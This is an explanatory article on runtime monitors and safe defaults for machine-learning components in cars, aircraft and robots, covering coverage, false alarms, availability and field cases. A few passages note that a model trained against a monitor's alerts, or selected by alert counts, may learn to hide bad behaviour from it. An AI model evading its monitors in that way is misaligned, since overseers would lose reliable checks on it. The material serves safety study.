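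Suppose 1 per cent of roads are hard to judge, and two friction programs each fail on a tenth of those roads and never elsewhere. Each then fails on one road in 1,000. Even if their failures on the hard roads are independent, they fail together on 1 per cent × 10 per cent × 10 per cent of all roads, or one in 10,000. That is a hundred times the one in a million predicted by multiplying their overall failure rates. To correct for this, engineers would need to know how difficulty varies from road to road for each program, which they usually can't measure.

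### A channel that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby avoid this problem by asking how likely the simpler channel is to contain any fault that could cause a critical failure, rather than how often it fails. They call a channel without such faults "perfect". A perfect channel must never fail critically, however long it operates, but it doesn't have to meet every detail of its specification.

The idea came from the protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain, in which either of two channels can shut the reactor down. The primary channel has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody thought anyone could plausibly claim it had no faults. It was required to fail on no more than one in a thousand demands, which are occasions when the reactor has to shut down. The secondary channel is hard-wired and much simpler, so engineers could plausibly claim that its design has no faults.

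Call the complicated channel A and the simple one B. Let pA be the probability that A fails on a demand and pB the probability that B is imperfect. The argument then has three steps:

1. The system fails only if both channels fail. If B is perfect, it never fails, so a system failure requires that A fails and B is imperfect.
2. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst about an imperfect B, namely that it fails every time A does.
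3. Whether B contains a fault is a fixed fact about B and doesn't change from one demand to the next. If pA is known, learning that B is imperfect says nothing more about whether A will fail on this demand. The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied, and the system fails with a probability of at most pA × pB.

The bound holds even if the simple channel has a fault that appears in exactly the situations that defeat the complicated one, because the second step already assumes this worst case. The formula for a doubtful monitor gives the same product if coverage is perfect whenever the monitor works.

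A claim of perfection also covers more hours of operation than a claim based on testing. Rushby notes in *Assurance For Increasingly Autonomous (IA) Safety Critical Systems* that after 100,000 hours without a failure, a program has only about a 50 per cent chance of running another 100,000 without one, and a negligible chance of doing so for the billion hours that all aircraft of one type may fly. But if there is a 90 per cent chance that a program has no faults, the chance that it never fails is at least 90 per cent, however many hours it runs.

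The weakness is that pB is hard to estimate. In their example, Littlewood and Rushby use one in a hundred, which they consider very conservative, but they admit that nobody has experience of assessing such probabilities. A very simple design, a formal proof and tests without a failure could support a low value. Even one failure in the final tests disproves the claim of perfection, and engineers then have to replace the whole channel.

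Rushby suggests applying the result to monitors around machine learning, because a monitor can have explicit requirements even though the network has none. He calls this a plausible theory that still needs practical investigation. Popov and Strigini (2010), in *Assessing Asymmetric Fault-Tolerant Software*, are more cautious about designs in which one part does the work and another checks it. They show that the difficulties of assessing similar parallel programs also affect these designs, though somewhat more subtly. Popov (2021), in *Conservative reliability assessment of a 2-channel software system*, re-examined the assumptions behind the results for a possibly perfect channel.

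The main obstacle for the friction monitor is that its developers already know it misses errors on wet leaves. If it is required to stop every dangerously high value, pB is 1 and the bound shows no reduction in risk. The developers could claim that it probably applies the thermometer rule perfectly, but they would still have to measure how well that rule detects dangerous estimates. Littlewood and Rushby make this distinction. A property such as "below 3 degrees" only indicates the danger, and how well it does so varies by situation, so engineers have to treat its effectiveness as a matter of reliability, not perfection.

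### Shared causes

Another limit is that both channels may depend on the same sensor or the same mistaken requirement. Littlewood and Rushby add a term C for the probability of such a common cause, and assume that the system then always fails. The bound becomes

C + (1 − C) × pA × pB

In their example, C, the probability of a common-cause fault, is one in 100,000, pA is one in 1,000 and pB is one in 100, so the probability of failure is at most about two in 100,000. If pA and pB were both one in 10,000, their product would be one in 100 million, but the total would still be about one in 100,000 because of C. British guidance for civil nuclear systems recommends not claiming a probability below one in 100,000 for common-cause faults.

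C also has to allow for the engineers' estimates of pA and pB not being independent. If they see the complicated channel fail in a test, they may suspect that everyone misunderstood the requirements, which would make them doubt the simple channel too. *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2013) deals with such doubts more generally. Littlewood and Rushby summarise an approach by Littlewood and Povyakalo as multiplying the claims and adding the doubts. For example, an engineer who is 95 per cent sure that pA is below one in 10,000, and 90 per cent sure of the same for pB, can be 85 per cent sure that the system fails less than once in 100 million demands.

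For a monitor that watches a continuously running component, Littlewood and Rushby replace C with a rate for failures of shared mechanisms. In the friction example, if a fault in the shared wheel-speed sensor causes 1 per cent of dangerous estimates and also prevents the monitor from detecting those estimates, coverage can't exceed 99 per cent.

Designers sometimes create such a link while trying to prevent false alarms. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because the tanks feeding them had run empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer controlling the fuel pumps had a fault that kept its commands from reaching them. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored its alarm unless both fuel-control computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably did this to avoid false alarms,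 since a working control computer could determine the fuel level more accurately. As a result, the alarm depended on a correct diagnosis of the system it was meant to check.

Deliberate attacks are even harder to express as a rate. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), a paper on learned control in mobile phone networks, notes that existing guarantees assume the monitor makes either no errors or random ones. An attacker who can corrupt the monitor's inputs may defeat it every time, so coverage measured under normal conditions is a poor guide to coverage during an attack.

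### Why coverage may not carry over to the next version

The formula p(1 − c) doesn't assume that the network and the monitor fail independently. Coverage counts only the cases where the network is dangerously wrong, so it already includes any tendency of the two to fail together. The drawback is that coverage describes the monitor's performance on one particular network's errors.

Suppose the friction monitor catches every dangerous overestimate on ice and none on wet leaves. The developers retrain the network on more winter pictures, and count its dangerous errors per million outputs:

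| Network | Errors on ice | Errors on leaves | Coverage | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90 | 10 | 90% | 10 |
| Retrained, leaves unchanged | 10 | 10 | 50% | 10 |
| Retrained, leaves slightly worse | 5 | 15 | 25% | 15 |

Both retrained networks make a fifth as many dangerous errors as the original, but one leaves the car no safer and the other makes it less safe. An engineer who assumed that the monitor still caught 90 per cent of these errors would expect two per million to get through.

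This undermines a convenient safety argument, in which engineers measure the monitor's coverage once, by extensive simulation, and then combine it with the error rate of each new network. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) call this solution "illusory" in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, a SAFECOMP conference paper. They found no earlier study of how improving a learned component affects its monitor, so they tested the effect in a driving simulator.

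### A simulated car with an improving driver

The learned component was a single neural network that turned sensor data directly into driving commands. Terrosi and colleagues trained it in the CARLA simulator by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the results of its own actions. They saved it at five stages of training, which they call C1 to C5. The monitor was the same for all five. It used conventional software and a simulated laser scanner to track objects ahead, and applied the emergency brake if the car got too close for its speed.

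Each version of the network drove the same 2,400 scenarios, made up of 150 starting points with set routes, each run at four levels of traffic with four random variations per level. The car first drove without the monitor until it crashed or reached its destination. The researchers then replayed the same drive with the monitor switched on, but let the monitor brake only in the last two seconds before the recorded crash, because an earlier false alarm might have slowed the car and kept it from meeting the hazard. Coverage was the share of crashes that the monitor prevented.

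With the lightest traffic, the network's crash rate without the monitor fell from 0.95 per kilometre for C1 to 0.29 for C5, though not steadily, since C3 was worse than C2. The monitor's coverage was 76 per cent for C1 and C2, 69 for C3, 72 for C4 and only 57 for C5. The two best networks, C2 and C5, compare as follows:

| Traffic | Crashes per km without monitor (C2, C5) | Coverage (C2, C5) | Crashes per km with monitor (C2, C5) |
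|---|---|---|---|
| 30 pedestrians, 15 vehicles | 0.50, 0.29 | 76%, 57% | 0.120, 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48, 0.32 | 73%, 54% | 0.130, 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69, 0.51 | 75%, 60% | 0.173, 0.204 |
| Twice both | 0.74, 0.55 | 74%, 60% | 0.192, 0.220 |

At every level of traffic, C5 crashed less often than C2 without the monitor but more often with it. The difference was largest with twice the vehicles, where C5 had 26 per cent fewer crashes than C2 when neither had the monitor, but 18 per cent more when both did. Predicting C5's crash rate from the coverage measured with C2 would have given 0.107 crashes per kilometre on average, but the actual rate was 0.174.

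The monitor still helped every version of the network, and the car with C5 was much safer than the car with C1. The evidence is stronger for the fall in coverage than for the rise in crashes. Each version had 600 drives at each traffic level, with at most one crash per drive, so the drop in coverage from 76 to 57 per cent is too large to be chance, while the 4 per cent increase in crashes with the lightest traffic could easily be due to chance.

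The numbers don't apply to real cars, because even the best version crashed about once every 3.5 kilometres in light traffic without the monitor. Terrosi and colleagues chose such an immature driver because it produced enough crashes to count, and they present the result as proof that the effect exists, not that it is common. All five versions came from the same training process, so another training run might have given different results.

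The study made the monitor look better than it would on the road, because in the simulation its braking could prevent a crash but never cause one. The false-alarm rate was between 0.4 and 1 per cent. If each simulation step counts separately, at ten steps a second that is one false alarm every 10 to 25 seconds on average, although they probably came in clusters. A real car that braked hard that often would risk being hit from behind. The study left out this risk, which is the s·q term.

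Terrosi and colleagues suggest repeating the experiment with better-trained networks and testing whether coverage drops further if developers use the monitor's alerts in training. A network trained to avoid alerts could learn to avoid exactly the errors the monitor can catch. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) raises a related concern that developers who choose between versions of an AI model by how often a monitor triggers might accidentally pick one that is better at hiding bad behaviour. The paper predicts this effect will be minor in practice, but gives no measurement to support that.

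Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the simulation. Strigini's group has instead worked on when evidence about one version of a system can support claims about another. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) had already set out the statistical form of such arguments, which need separate support for the claim that the new system is at least as safe as the old one. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022) apply the approach to autonomous vehicles in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*. In the simulation, that claim would have held for C5 as a driver but not for the car with its monitor.

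### What engineers have to measure

Before engineers relax the demands on a network, they need to know how often it produces dangerous outputs in the conditions where it will operate, and what share of those outputs the monitor rejects (its coverage). To show 99 per cent coverage with 95 per cent confidence, they need about 300 independent dangerous outputs, and the monitor must reject all of them. To show 99.99 per cent with the same confidence, they need about 30,000, again with none missed. Repeated pictures of the same icy bend don't count as independent cases.

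A network that is dangerously wrong once in 10,000 outputs takes about three million outputs to produce 300 dangerous ones. But if no dangerous value gets past the monitor in three million outputs, that alone shows missed errors are rarer than one in a million. Measuring p and c separately therefore saves no testing if engineers wait for errors to happen.

Engineers save testing only if they can provoke errors, for example by simulating ice or altering pictures, and if the provoked errors resemble the real ones. In *Fault Injection and Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant Systems*, Arlat, Costes and colleagues (1993) developed a method for conventional computers that measures coverage by deliberately introducing faults, then combines the result with a model of how faults actually occur. For the friction monitor, engineers could measure coverage separately for ice, leaves, standing water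 and other causes, and weight each result by how often the current network makes that kind of error. After retraining the network, they would have to measure those frequencies again and check that the coverage for each cause still holds. Terrosi and colleagues conclude that the network and monitor need to be assessed together after every change to the network.

The false-alarm rate is easier to measure, because false alarms are much more common than dangerous errors. To find q, engineers have to measure the true friction of the road separately whenever the monitor sends its default. They can look for shared causes by disconnecting or corrupting each shared sensor and checking whether the monitor still responds. Testing can also reduce doubt about the monitor's design, but a claim as strong as 0.1 per cent would need review or proof of the code and its assumptions, such as the thermometer's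 units.

Some uncertainty will remain when the first cars go on the road. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) show how evidence gathered before road testing can reduce the number of miles needed to demonstrate a very low accident rate. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) proposes starting with limited operation and expanding it as safe experience accumulates. The safety claim for a small fleet only has to cover its next few months, so it is much weaker than a claim about every car over its whole life. If the manufacturer retrains the network during that period, it can count the earlier experience only with evidence that the new network and the old monitor together are at least as safe as the previous pair.

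## Why is a system that always gives the safe default of little use?

The easiest way to keep a network's errors from reaching the driving program is to reject everything the network produces. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) describes a monitor so restrictive that every input triggers a warning. It calls such a monitor undesirable because the monitored network is safe "although the performance is bad". More exactly, the system is as safe as its default. Coverage is 100 per cent, the substitution rate is 1, and the residual hazard is the chance that the default itself is dangerous.

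In the friction example, a car that always assumes a friction coefficient of 0.1 has to drive at about 34 km/h instead of 90 to stop within the same 46 metres. A 90-kilometre trip then takes about two hours and 40 minutes instead of one hour, even on a dry road. The car also wouldn't need its camera, network and monitor to estimate friction, because one line of code could set the value to 0.1.

Bensalem and colleagues say engineers use machine learning because it handles functions nobody can program directly and because a model also works well on inputs it has not seen. A constant default gives up both advantages. Their proposed monitor therefore comes with two guarantees. It groups the network's past decisions into regions where the network was right and regions where it was wrong, and accepts a new decision only if it falls in a region where the network was right. The first guarantee limits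 how often a region's label is wrong. The second concerns how likely a future input is to fall in any known region, which affects how often the system can use the network. They leave combining the two guarantees to future work.

### The demand a trusted monitor can't lower

Suppose the manufacturer wants the car to use the learned estimate at least 99 per cent of the time. The substitution rate s can then be at most 1 per cent. Since s = p·c + (1 − p)·f, it is never lower than p·c, even if the monitor raises no false alarms. If S is the highest acceptable substitution rate, the network may produce dangerous outputs at a rate of at most

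p = (S − f) / (c − f)

Suppose a system may give the safe default for at most 1 per cent of outputs. If its monitor has a false-alarm rate of 0.5 per cent and catches nearly all of the network's errors, the network can be wrong on about one output in 200. If the false-alarm rate is above 1 per cent, no network is good enough, because the false alarms alone exceed the limit.

The safety target sets a separate limit on p. The table compares the two for a target of one missed error per million outputs, assuming a harmless default and no false alarms:

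| Coverage | Dangerous outputs that safety allows | Dangerous outputs that 99% availability allows |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 99 |
| 99.99% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 99.9999% | Any number | 1 in 100 |

Up to a coverage of 99.99 per cent, the safety requirement is stricter than the availability requirement, so a better monitor allows a worse network. Above that, the availability requirement is stricter, and a better monitor no longer helps. In the last row, even a network that is dangerously wrong every time would meet the safety requirement, because the monitor would reject almost all of its outputs, but the car would then drive at only 34 km/h.

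Errors not included in p also reduce availability. A network that reports a friction of 0.1 on every road makes no dangerous errors and gives the monitor nothing to reject, but the car drives as slowly as it would without the network. The network therefore needs its own performance requirement, which engineers can't relax however much they trust the monitor. For instance, its estimate on dry asphalt might have to be above 0.6 in 95 per cent of cases.

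Current vision networks are often far from such targets. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tested a small network that finds the runway in images of a landing approach. It made an error on about 20 per cent of 2,212 synthetic test images, under a strict rule for how closely its box had to match the real runway. A perfect monitor would reject all of those, leaving the aircraft without a runway position about a fifth of the time. A larger network might do better, but Ferreira and colleagues cite about 91 per cent accuracy for the best classifier on ImageNet, a standard image collection. If every mistake mattered, a perfect monitor for that classifier would still reject about one image in eleven.

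### Forty substitutions an hour

Real monitors also reject acceptable outputs. Suppose 0.1 per cent of the friction estimates are dangerous, and the monitor rejects 99.9 per cent of those and 1 per cent of the others. At one estimate a second, the network produces 3,600 an hour. The monitor rejects nearly all of the 3.6 or so that are dangerous, but also about 36 good ones. The car therefore switches to the default about 40 times an hour, and only about 9 per cent of those switches replace a dangerous estimate.

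This monitor does well on safety, missing a dangerous estimate only about once in 280 hours. Its substitution rate is 1.1 per cent, but the loss of service is larger because, with the gradual return described earlier, the car needs about eight seconds to get back to its normal estimate after a rejection. Forty separate substitutions therefore take up more than five minutes, or about 9 per cent of the hour.

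A better network doesn't solve this. If the developers reduce dangerous estimates to 0.01 per cent, the number of false alarms hardly changes, so the share of substitutions that are justified falls to about 1 per cent. For half of the substitutions to be justified, the false-alarm rate has to be about as low as the rate of dangerous estimates, so it must fall as those estimates become rarer.

If ten out of eleven slowdowns are false alarms, drivers have little reason to trust the system when it slows down. Many would probably override it or switch it off, and the monitor has no coverage while it is off. If the default is to hand control to a person, the interruptions can be worse than slow driving. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), which compares monitors for a car's object detector, warns that frequent false alarms lead to frequent requests for the driver to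 take over. Designers may also respond to false alarms by suppressing them, as they probably did with the fuel warning on the Airbus A340.

The average of 40 an hour also hides large differences between trips. The thermometer rule may reject good estimates all day in cold, dry weather but reject none in summer. A car that uses its network 99 per cent of the time over a year could still spend three or four whole days in January on the safe default, so an availability target should specify the conditions it applies to.

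### Provoked rejections

An attacker can exploit a cautious system without causing any dangerous output. To make the friction monitor pass an estimate of 0.8 on ice, the attacker has to fool the network and satisfy every check, but they can cause a rejection by making just one check fail, for example by shining a bright light into the camera. The monitor then works as specified, and the car slows to 34 km/h.

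*Too Afraid to Drive* (2022) describes such attacks on the planning software of autonomous cars. At a junction with stop signs on all four sides, the open-source driving system Apollo lets vehicles that arrived earlier go first. Apollo counts a car or bicycle as waiting in a lane if it is within five metres of the lane's centre, although a typical motorway lane is only 3.6 metres wide. It therefore also waits for bicycles parked beside the road. Two parked bicycles were enough to hold a car indefinitely at the stop line of an otherwise empty junction. The fault was in a planning rule, not a monitor, but the attack works the same way, by triggering a cautious response to something harmless.

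A more accurate rule would help in that case, because a limit nearer to half the lane's width would exclude most bicycles parked off the road. The friction monitor is harder to protect, because a blinded camera is a valid reason to reject the estimate. Making the monitor ignore repeated rejections would turn a denial of service into a collision risk. A better defence is a less restrictive default. If the car can fall back on the weather-based friction table described earlier, a blinded camera slows it much less on a warm, dry day.

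### Measuring the gain and the cost

To compare monitors, engineers need to measure how each one affects the system's usefulness as well as its safety. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* defines safety gain as the danger the monitor removes, residual hazard as the danger that remains, and availability cost as the progress towards the system's goal that the monitor takes away.

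In the simplest version, every missed error counts as one unit of hazard and every false alarm as one unit of lost service. Safety gain is p·c, residual hazard is p(1 − c), and availability loss is (1 − p)·f. Safety gain plus residual hazard equals p, the network's error rate, and safety gain plus availability loss equals the substitution rate. This version leaves out the danger of the default itself.

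The full version scores everything that happens after an output, which can give a very different result. In the paper's example, a simulated car brakes for pedestrians, and a monitor stops the car if the picture loses contrast or objects appear implausibly suddenly in front of it. The researchers ran one scenario 53 times with disturbances such as smoke, rain and sun flare. The monitor looked good when scored picture by picture, with a safety gain of 0.187, a residual hazard of 0.060 and an availability cost of 0.065. It prevented half of the accidents over whole drives, but reduced the time the car was moving by 80 per cent.

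The availability cost rose so much because a single alarm ended the drive. Even with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent per picture, a run of 220 pictures would have about an 11 per cent chance of finishing without a false alarm, if the alarms were independent. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) accounts for this effect by defining false-alarm risk as the probability of at least one alarm anywhere in a safe text. The driving experiment exaggerates the availability cost, because a real car could start again after stopping. Its safety result also rests on only about eight accidents, 15 per cent of 53 runs.

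In another experiment, false alarms reduced safety itself. A drone that has lost its position looks for somewhere to land, and a network marks which parts of the picture are roads, buildings, trees and so on. The monitor re-examines each proposed landing zone in higher resolution and rejects it if it contains a road or building. If no zone is left, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute where it is. The monitor removed about 80 per cent of the hazard when measured by the bad zones it rejected, but only about a third when measured by where the drone landed. Rejecting a good zone can leave the drone with no other safe option, so on some pictures the monitor made the outcome less safe.

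### How much better than chance?

A monitor's safety gain means little unless we also know how many outputs it rejected. A monitor that ignores its input and rejects outputs at random, at a rate s, achieves a safety gain of p·s. A useful monitor must achieve a clearly larger gain at the same rejection rate.

Dario and colleagues tested three monitors on the runway network. One checked whether the aircraft's position and attitude were within the planned approach. Another checked whether the picture's brightness, saturation, entropy (a measure of how varied the pixels are) and amount of edges were normal for the training pictures. The third compared values inside the network with those recorded when it had been right. The table adds the gain that random rejection would have achieved at the same rate, calculated from the paper's figures:

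| Monitor | Safety gain | Gain from random rejection | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position and attitude | 0.046 | 0.041 | 0.156 | 0.159 |
| Picture properties | 0.041 | 0.039 | 0.161 | 0.150 |
| Values inside the network | 0.040 | 0.021 | 0.162 | 0.066 |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.082 | 0.105 | 0.311 |

Together, the monitors caught about half of the errors, but they rejected 41 per cent of all pictures to do so. The network was still wrong on nearly 18 per cent of the pictures that passed, compared with 20 per cent without any monitor. The monitor that looked inside the network did about twice as well as chance, while the other two did barely better than chance. These figures may understate the value of the position check, because an aircraft outside its planned approach should perhaps not use the network even if the answer is right.

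On deliberately degraded pictures, the monitor of picture properties came close to always giving the safe default. With strong Gaussian noise, the network was wrong on 82 per cent of pictures, and the monitor reduced the residual hazard to zero by rejecting every picture. With mild noise, it also left no hazard, but it rejected nearly all the pictures even though the network was right on about two thirds of them. Dario and colleagues consider a high rejection rate acceptable for abnormal pictures because they are rare in practice, but conclude that current availability is too low for safety-critical use.

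*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* compared five monitors that predict an object detector's mistakes from the weather, the scene and the picture quality. One of the five decided at random, and two of the others reduced hazard no more than it did. The paper also counted separately the misses that could lead to a collision with a stopped car ahead. A neural-network monitor caught about 85 per cent of these but wrongly rejected 77 per cent of all pictures. The paper's own monitor, based on readable rules, reduced availability by only 3 per cent, and the paper argues that it protects the detector without harming availability. But its safety gain was zero, so it caught none of the dangerous misses. There were only about a dozen of these misses, too few to rank the monitors reliably.

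### Choosing a threshold

Most monitors compute a score and reject an output when the score crosses a threshold. A stricter threshold catches more dangerous outputs but also raises more false alarms. If the system has a fixed limit on residual hazard, engineers can discard every threshold that leaves more hazard than the limit allows, then choose the remaining one that reduces availability least. If none remains, or if the loss of availability is unacceptable, they have to improve the network, the monitor or the default.

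Where there is room to choose, they can compare costs. Let B be the benefit of replacing one dangerous output and K the cost of one false alarm. The monitor is worth having if its false-alarm rate is below

f = p/(1 − p) × c × B/K

In the example with 40 substitutions an hour, the monitor is worth having only if B is more than about ten times K. B probably is that large, because a needless slowdown wastes only a few seconds, while an overestimate on ice can kill someone.

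A monitor with the same average can still have a badly chosen threshold. Suppose a looser setting catches 99 per cent of dangerous estimates with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, and a stricter one catches 99.9 per cent with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. Moving to the stricter setting catches nine more dangerous estimates per million outputs and adds about 9,000 false alarms. Each extra catch comes with about 1,000 false alarms, so the stricter setting is worthwhile only if B is more than 1,000 times K. Engineers should therefore weigh the catches and false alarms that each step adds, because the average over the whole monitor looks much more favourable.

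*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) derives a break-even rate of this kind for simulated robot arms that use learned models to follow written instructions. When a monitor raises an alarm, the robot stops, resets and tries again. Stopping a failing attempt saves the time it would have wasted, but stopping a good one adds a reset and another attempt. Even a detector that recognised every failure immediately would break even at a false-alarm rate of only 2.0 to 3.3 per cent. With one simple monitor, set to a nominal rate of 5 per cent, completing a task took longer than it did with no intervention. The real monitors passed on conventional measures of detection and timing in 61 of 75 comparisons, but none of 15 comparisons showed that acting on their alarms saved anything.

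Failures in these experiments only wasted time, so the limits would be higher for a monitor that prevents injuries. The experiments also show that an alarm's usefulness depends heavily on the response to it. One of the robot models failed in 66 attempts at a set of varied tasks. Only 14 of those attempts included a moment from which simply continuing had a reasonable chance of success. When the robot could also perform a short scripted recovery (freezing, releasing its grip if necessary and pulling back), the number rose to 34. The same script made recovery less likely in some other conditions, so a fallback needs testing for each use.

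The suitable threshold for raising an alarm also depends on the response to it. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) tested a monitor for software agents, programs in which a language model carries out a task in many steps. The monitor detects failing runs by how often the agent loops. At a strict threshold, it raised no false alarms but caught only 11.3 per cent of the failures. The paper recommends this setting for resetting agents automatically. A more sensitive threshold caught 85.2 per cent of the failures, and 86.4 per cent of the alarms were correct. The paper considers this setting suitable for alerting a person.

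Those percentages depend on how common failures were in the test. If half of the runs had failed, the sensitive setting would have flagged about 13 per cent of the good ones. If only one run in 1,000 failed and the detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, fewer than 1 per cent of the alarms would correspond to real failures. A threshold chosen on a test set with many failures can therefore be useless in a system that rarely fails.

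Even a well-chosen threshold may give more false alarms once conditions change. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) compared a fixed threshold with one that adjusts during operation, again on simulated robots. The adjusting monitor's false-alarm rate stayed between 8 and 9 per cent in most tests, close to its target, while an earlier method with fixed limits reached 23 per cent. When several conditions changed at once, the adjusting monitor's rate rose to between 19 and 37 per cent.

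The rule for updating the threshold also affects how many failures the monitor catches. When the monitor updated its threshold after every attempt, false alarms almost disappeared, but it flagged only 29 per cent of the failing attempts because failures shifted its baseline for normal behaviour. When it updated the threshold only after successful attempts, it flagged 94 per cent, with a false-alarm rate of about 8 per cent. If a safe-default monitor's threshold moves during operation, engineers also have to assure the updating rule, and the coverage they measured before release may no longer apply.

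## What have built and tested systems shown?

A monitor can keep false alarms rare by waiting until the last moment at which its fallback still works. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), in service on American fighter aircraft since 2014, works this way. Because it overrides a human pilot rather than a learned component, its record is good evidence about trusted monitors and fallbacks in general, but not about how well they work around a neural network.

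### Ground collision avoidance in fighters

Pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because a hard turn has made them unconscious, they have lost their sense of direction, or they have concentrated too long on a target. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 26 per cent of aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes.

In *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17*, Hook and Skoog describe how the monitor works. It tracks the aircraft's position, its motion and the terrain ahead. It then predicts where an escape manoeuvre would take the aircraft, allowing for uncertainty, and calculates how much time is left to begin the manoeuvre. If time runs out, it checks the integrity of its data and pulls the aircraft up. According to Defence Blog, the pilot can override it.

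The US Air Force's Air Combat Command requires the system to activate only when necessary to prevent a collision. Air Force Magazine reports that the system's first save pulled a pilot out of a steep strafing attack a split second before impact. Acting this late keeps the substitution rate low. Fighter pilots often fly close to the ground on purpose, and they would probably switch off a system that kept interrupting them.

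Auto GCAS has saved 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, according to the official record in the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*. The manufacturer Lockheed Martin's page, *Auto GCAS*, lists 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* adds three F-22s, including one whose pilot became disoriented over Alaska in June 2020. The US Navy plans to install the system on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

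The laboratory says the system can prevent 98 per cent of these crashes, but a count of saves alone can't confirm that figure. To measure coverage in service, the Air Force would also have to count the aircraft that hit the ground with the system switched on. To measure false alarms, it would have to count every activation, including those where the pilot was about to pull up anyway.

Counting a save also requires a judgement about what would have happened without the system. Thuloweit, in *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, describes a trainee who lost consciousness in an F-16 and survived because the system flew the recovery. But pilots sometimes wake up in time. NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) reports that in December 2025 a Taiwanese pilot passed out in an F-16 without the system. The aircraft fell from 20,000 to 6,000 feet before calls from another pilot woke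 him, and he landed safely. A few of the credited saves might have ended the same way without the system. Two other Taiwanese pilots, in 2020 and 2022, lost consciousness in F-16s without the system and died.

Another Taiwanese F-16 crashed into the sea in January 2026. A former F-16 instructor warned against blaming the missing system, because it relies on data from the aircraft's mission computer and would not have worked if that computer had failed. A computer failure that also contributed to the emergency, for example by blanking the pilot's instruments, would be a common-cause failure.

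Auto GCAS has an easier task than most monitors around learned components. The ground doesn't move, the monitor can compare the aircraft's path with stored terrain data, and climbing is nearly always safer than continuing toward the terrain. The friction monitor has no map of the road's grip, and its default can cause a rear-end collision.

Hook and Skoog describe how NASA later extended the idea to drones, with separate monitors for terrain, other aircraft, airspace boundaries and forced landings. These monitors can trigger conflicting manoeuvres. For example, turning away from an airspace boundary may take the drone towards a hill. The system therefore ranks the possible consequences and acts to avoid the worst one, putting human life before the vehicle. Hook and Skoog say this work prompted the 2017 ASTM standard for runtime assurance.

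Such monitors on an F-16 may come to override a learned function. *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that the US Air Force and the defence research agency DARPA are flying F-16s modified for AI control, with a person supervising.

### Keeping a taxiing aircraft on the centreline

A taxiing aircraft moves slowly and can usually stop, which makes it a convenient test for a learned component. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a system that Collins Aerospace built for a DARPA programme. A neural network estimates the position of the runway or taxiway centreline from camera images, and the aircraft steers by that estimate. The monitors have to keep the aircraft on the pavement without stopping it on the runway more often than necessary.

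Three conventional monitors estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline in different ways. One adds up velocity readings from GPS, another finds the painted line by its edges and pattern, and the third adds up measured accelerations. The system normally uses the GPS estimate, but switches to the painted line if GPS is unavailable or less accurate. It uses the accelerations only when it has neither. Adding up readings also adds up their errors, so the system uses the painted line to correct the GPS position from time to time.

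A conventional program then predicts where the aircraft would come to a stop and commands it to keep normal speed, slow down or stop. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives both the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates. Another monitor checks whether the current image resembles the training data, which helps the system decide when to return to normal speed after slowing or stopping. Engineers used formal specifications to generate the programs that select the monitor and the speed command, with a proof that the programs were correct.

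The team trained the network badly to provoke errors. They trained one version only on morning images and tested it at four in the afternoon, and trained another only on afternoon images and tested it at noon. In both cases the monitors intervened to keep the aircraft safe. Cofer doesn't report the number of runs, runway departures or stops, so the demonstration shows that the mechanism works but not how reliably. It also tests the monitors on large, persistent errors, which are easier to detect than the rare errors of a well-trained network.

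Cofer asks whether engineers can build monitors and fallbacks that are easier to verify than the network. They probably can for taxiing, but then the network may be hard to justify, because GPS accurate enough to check the network's estimate could often be used to steer the aircraft as well. The network is most useful when GPS is poor, which is also when the monitors have less to compare it with.

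A NASA-led team studied the same task in the flight simulator X-Plane. *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* (He, Schumann and Yu, 2022) describes a monitor whose rules can refer to time. For example, it raises an alarm if the aircraft's heading is more than 10 degrees off and doesn't return to within 8 degrees in about ten seconds. Brief errors in the network's output are usually harmless because the steering controller corrects them, so the monitor can ignore them and avoid false alarms. The fallback can be dead reckoning (working out the position from the last known position and the movement since) or stopping and contacting a remote operator.

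The team had to decide how far from the centreline the aircraft could stray before the monitor intervened. They simulated runs from many starting positions and headings. Almost none stayed within 30 feet of the line, about half stayed within 40 feet, and all stayed within 50. A limit of 30 feet would therefore trigger the fallback on nearly every run, but too wide a limit would let the aircraft leave the runway. Because the team varied the starting positions deliberately, these proportions don't predict how often the fallback would act in normal taxiing.

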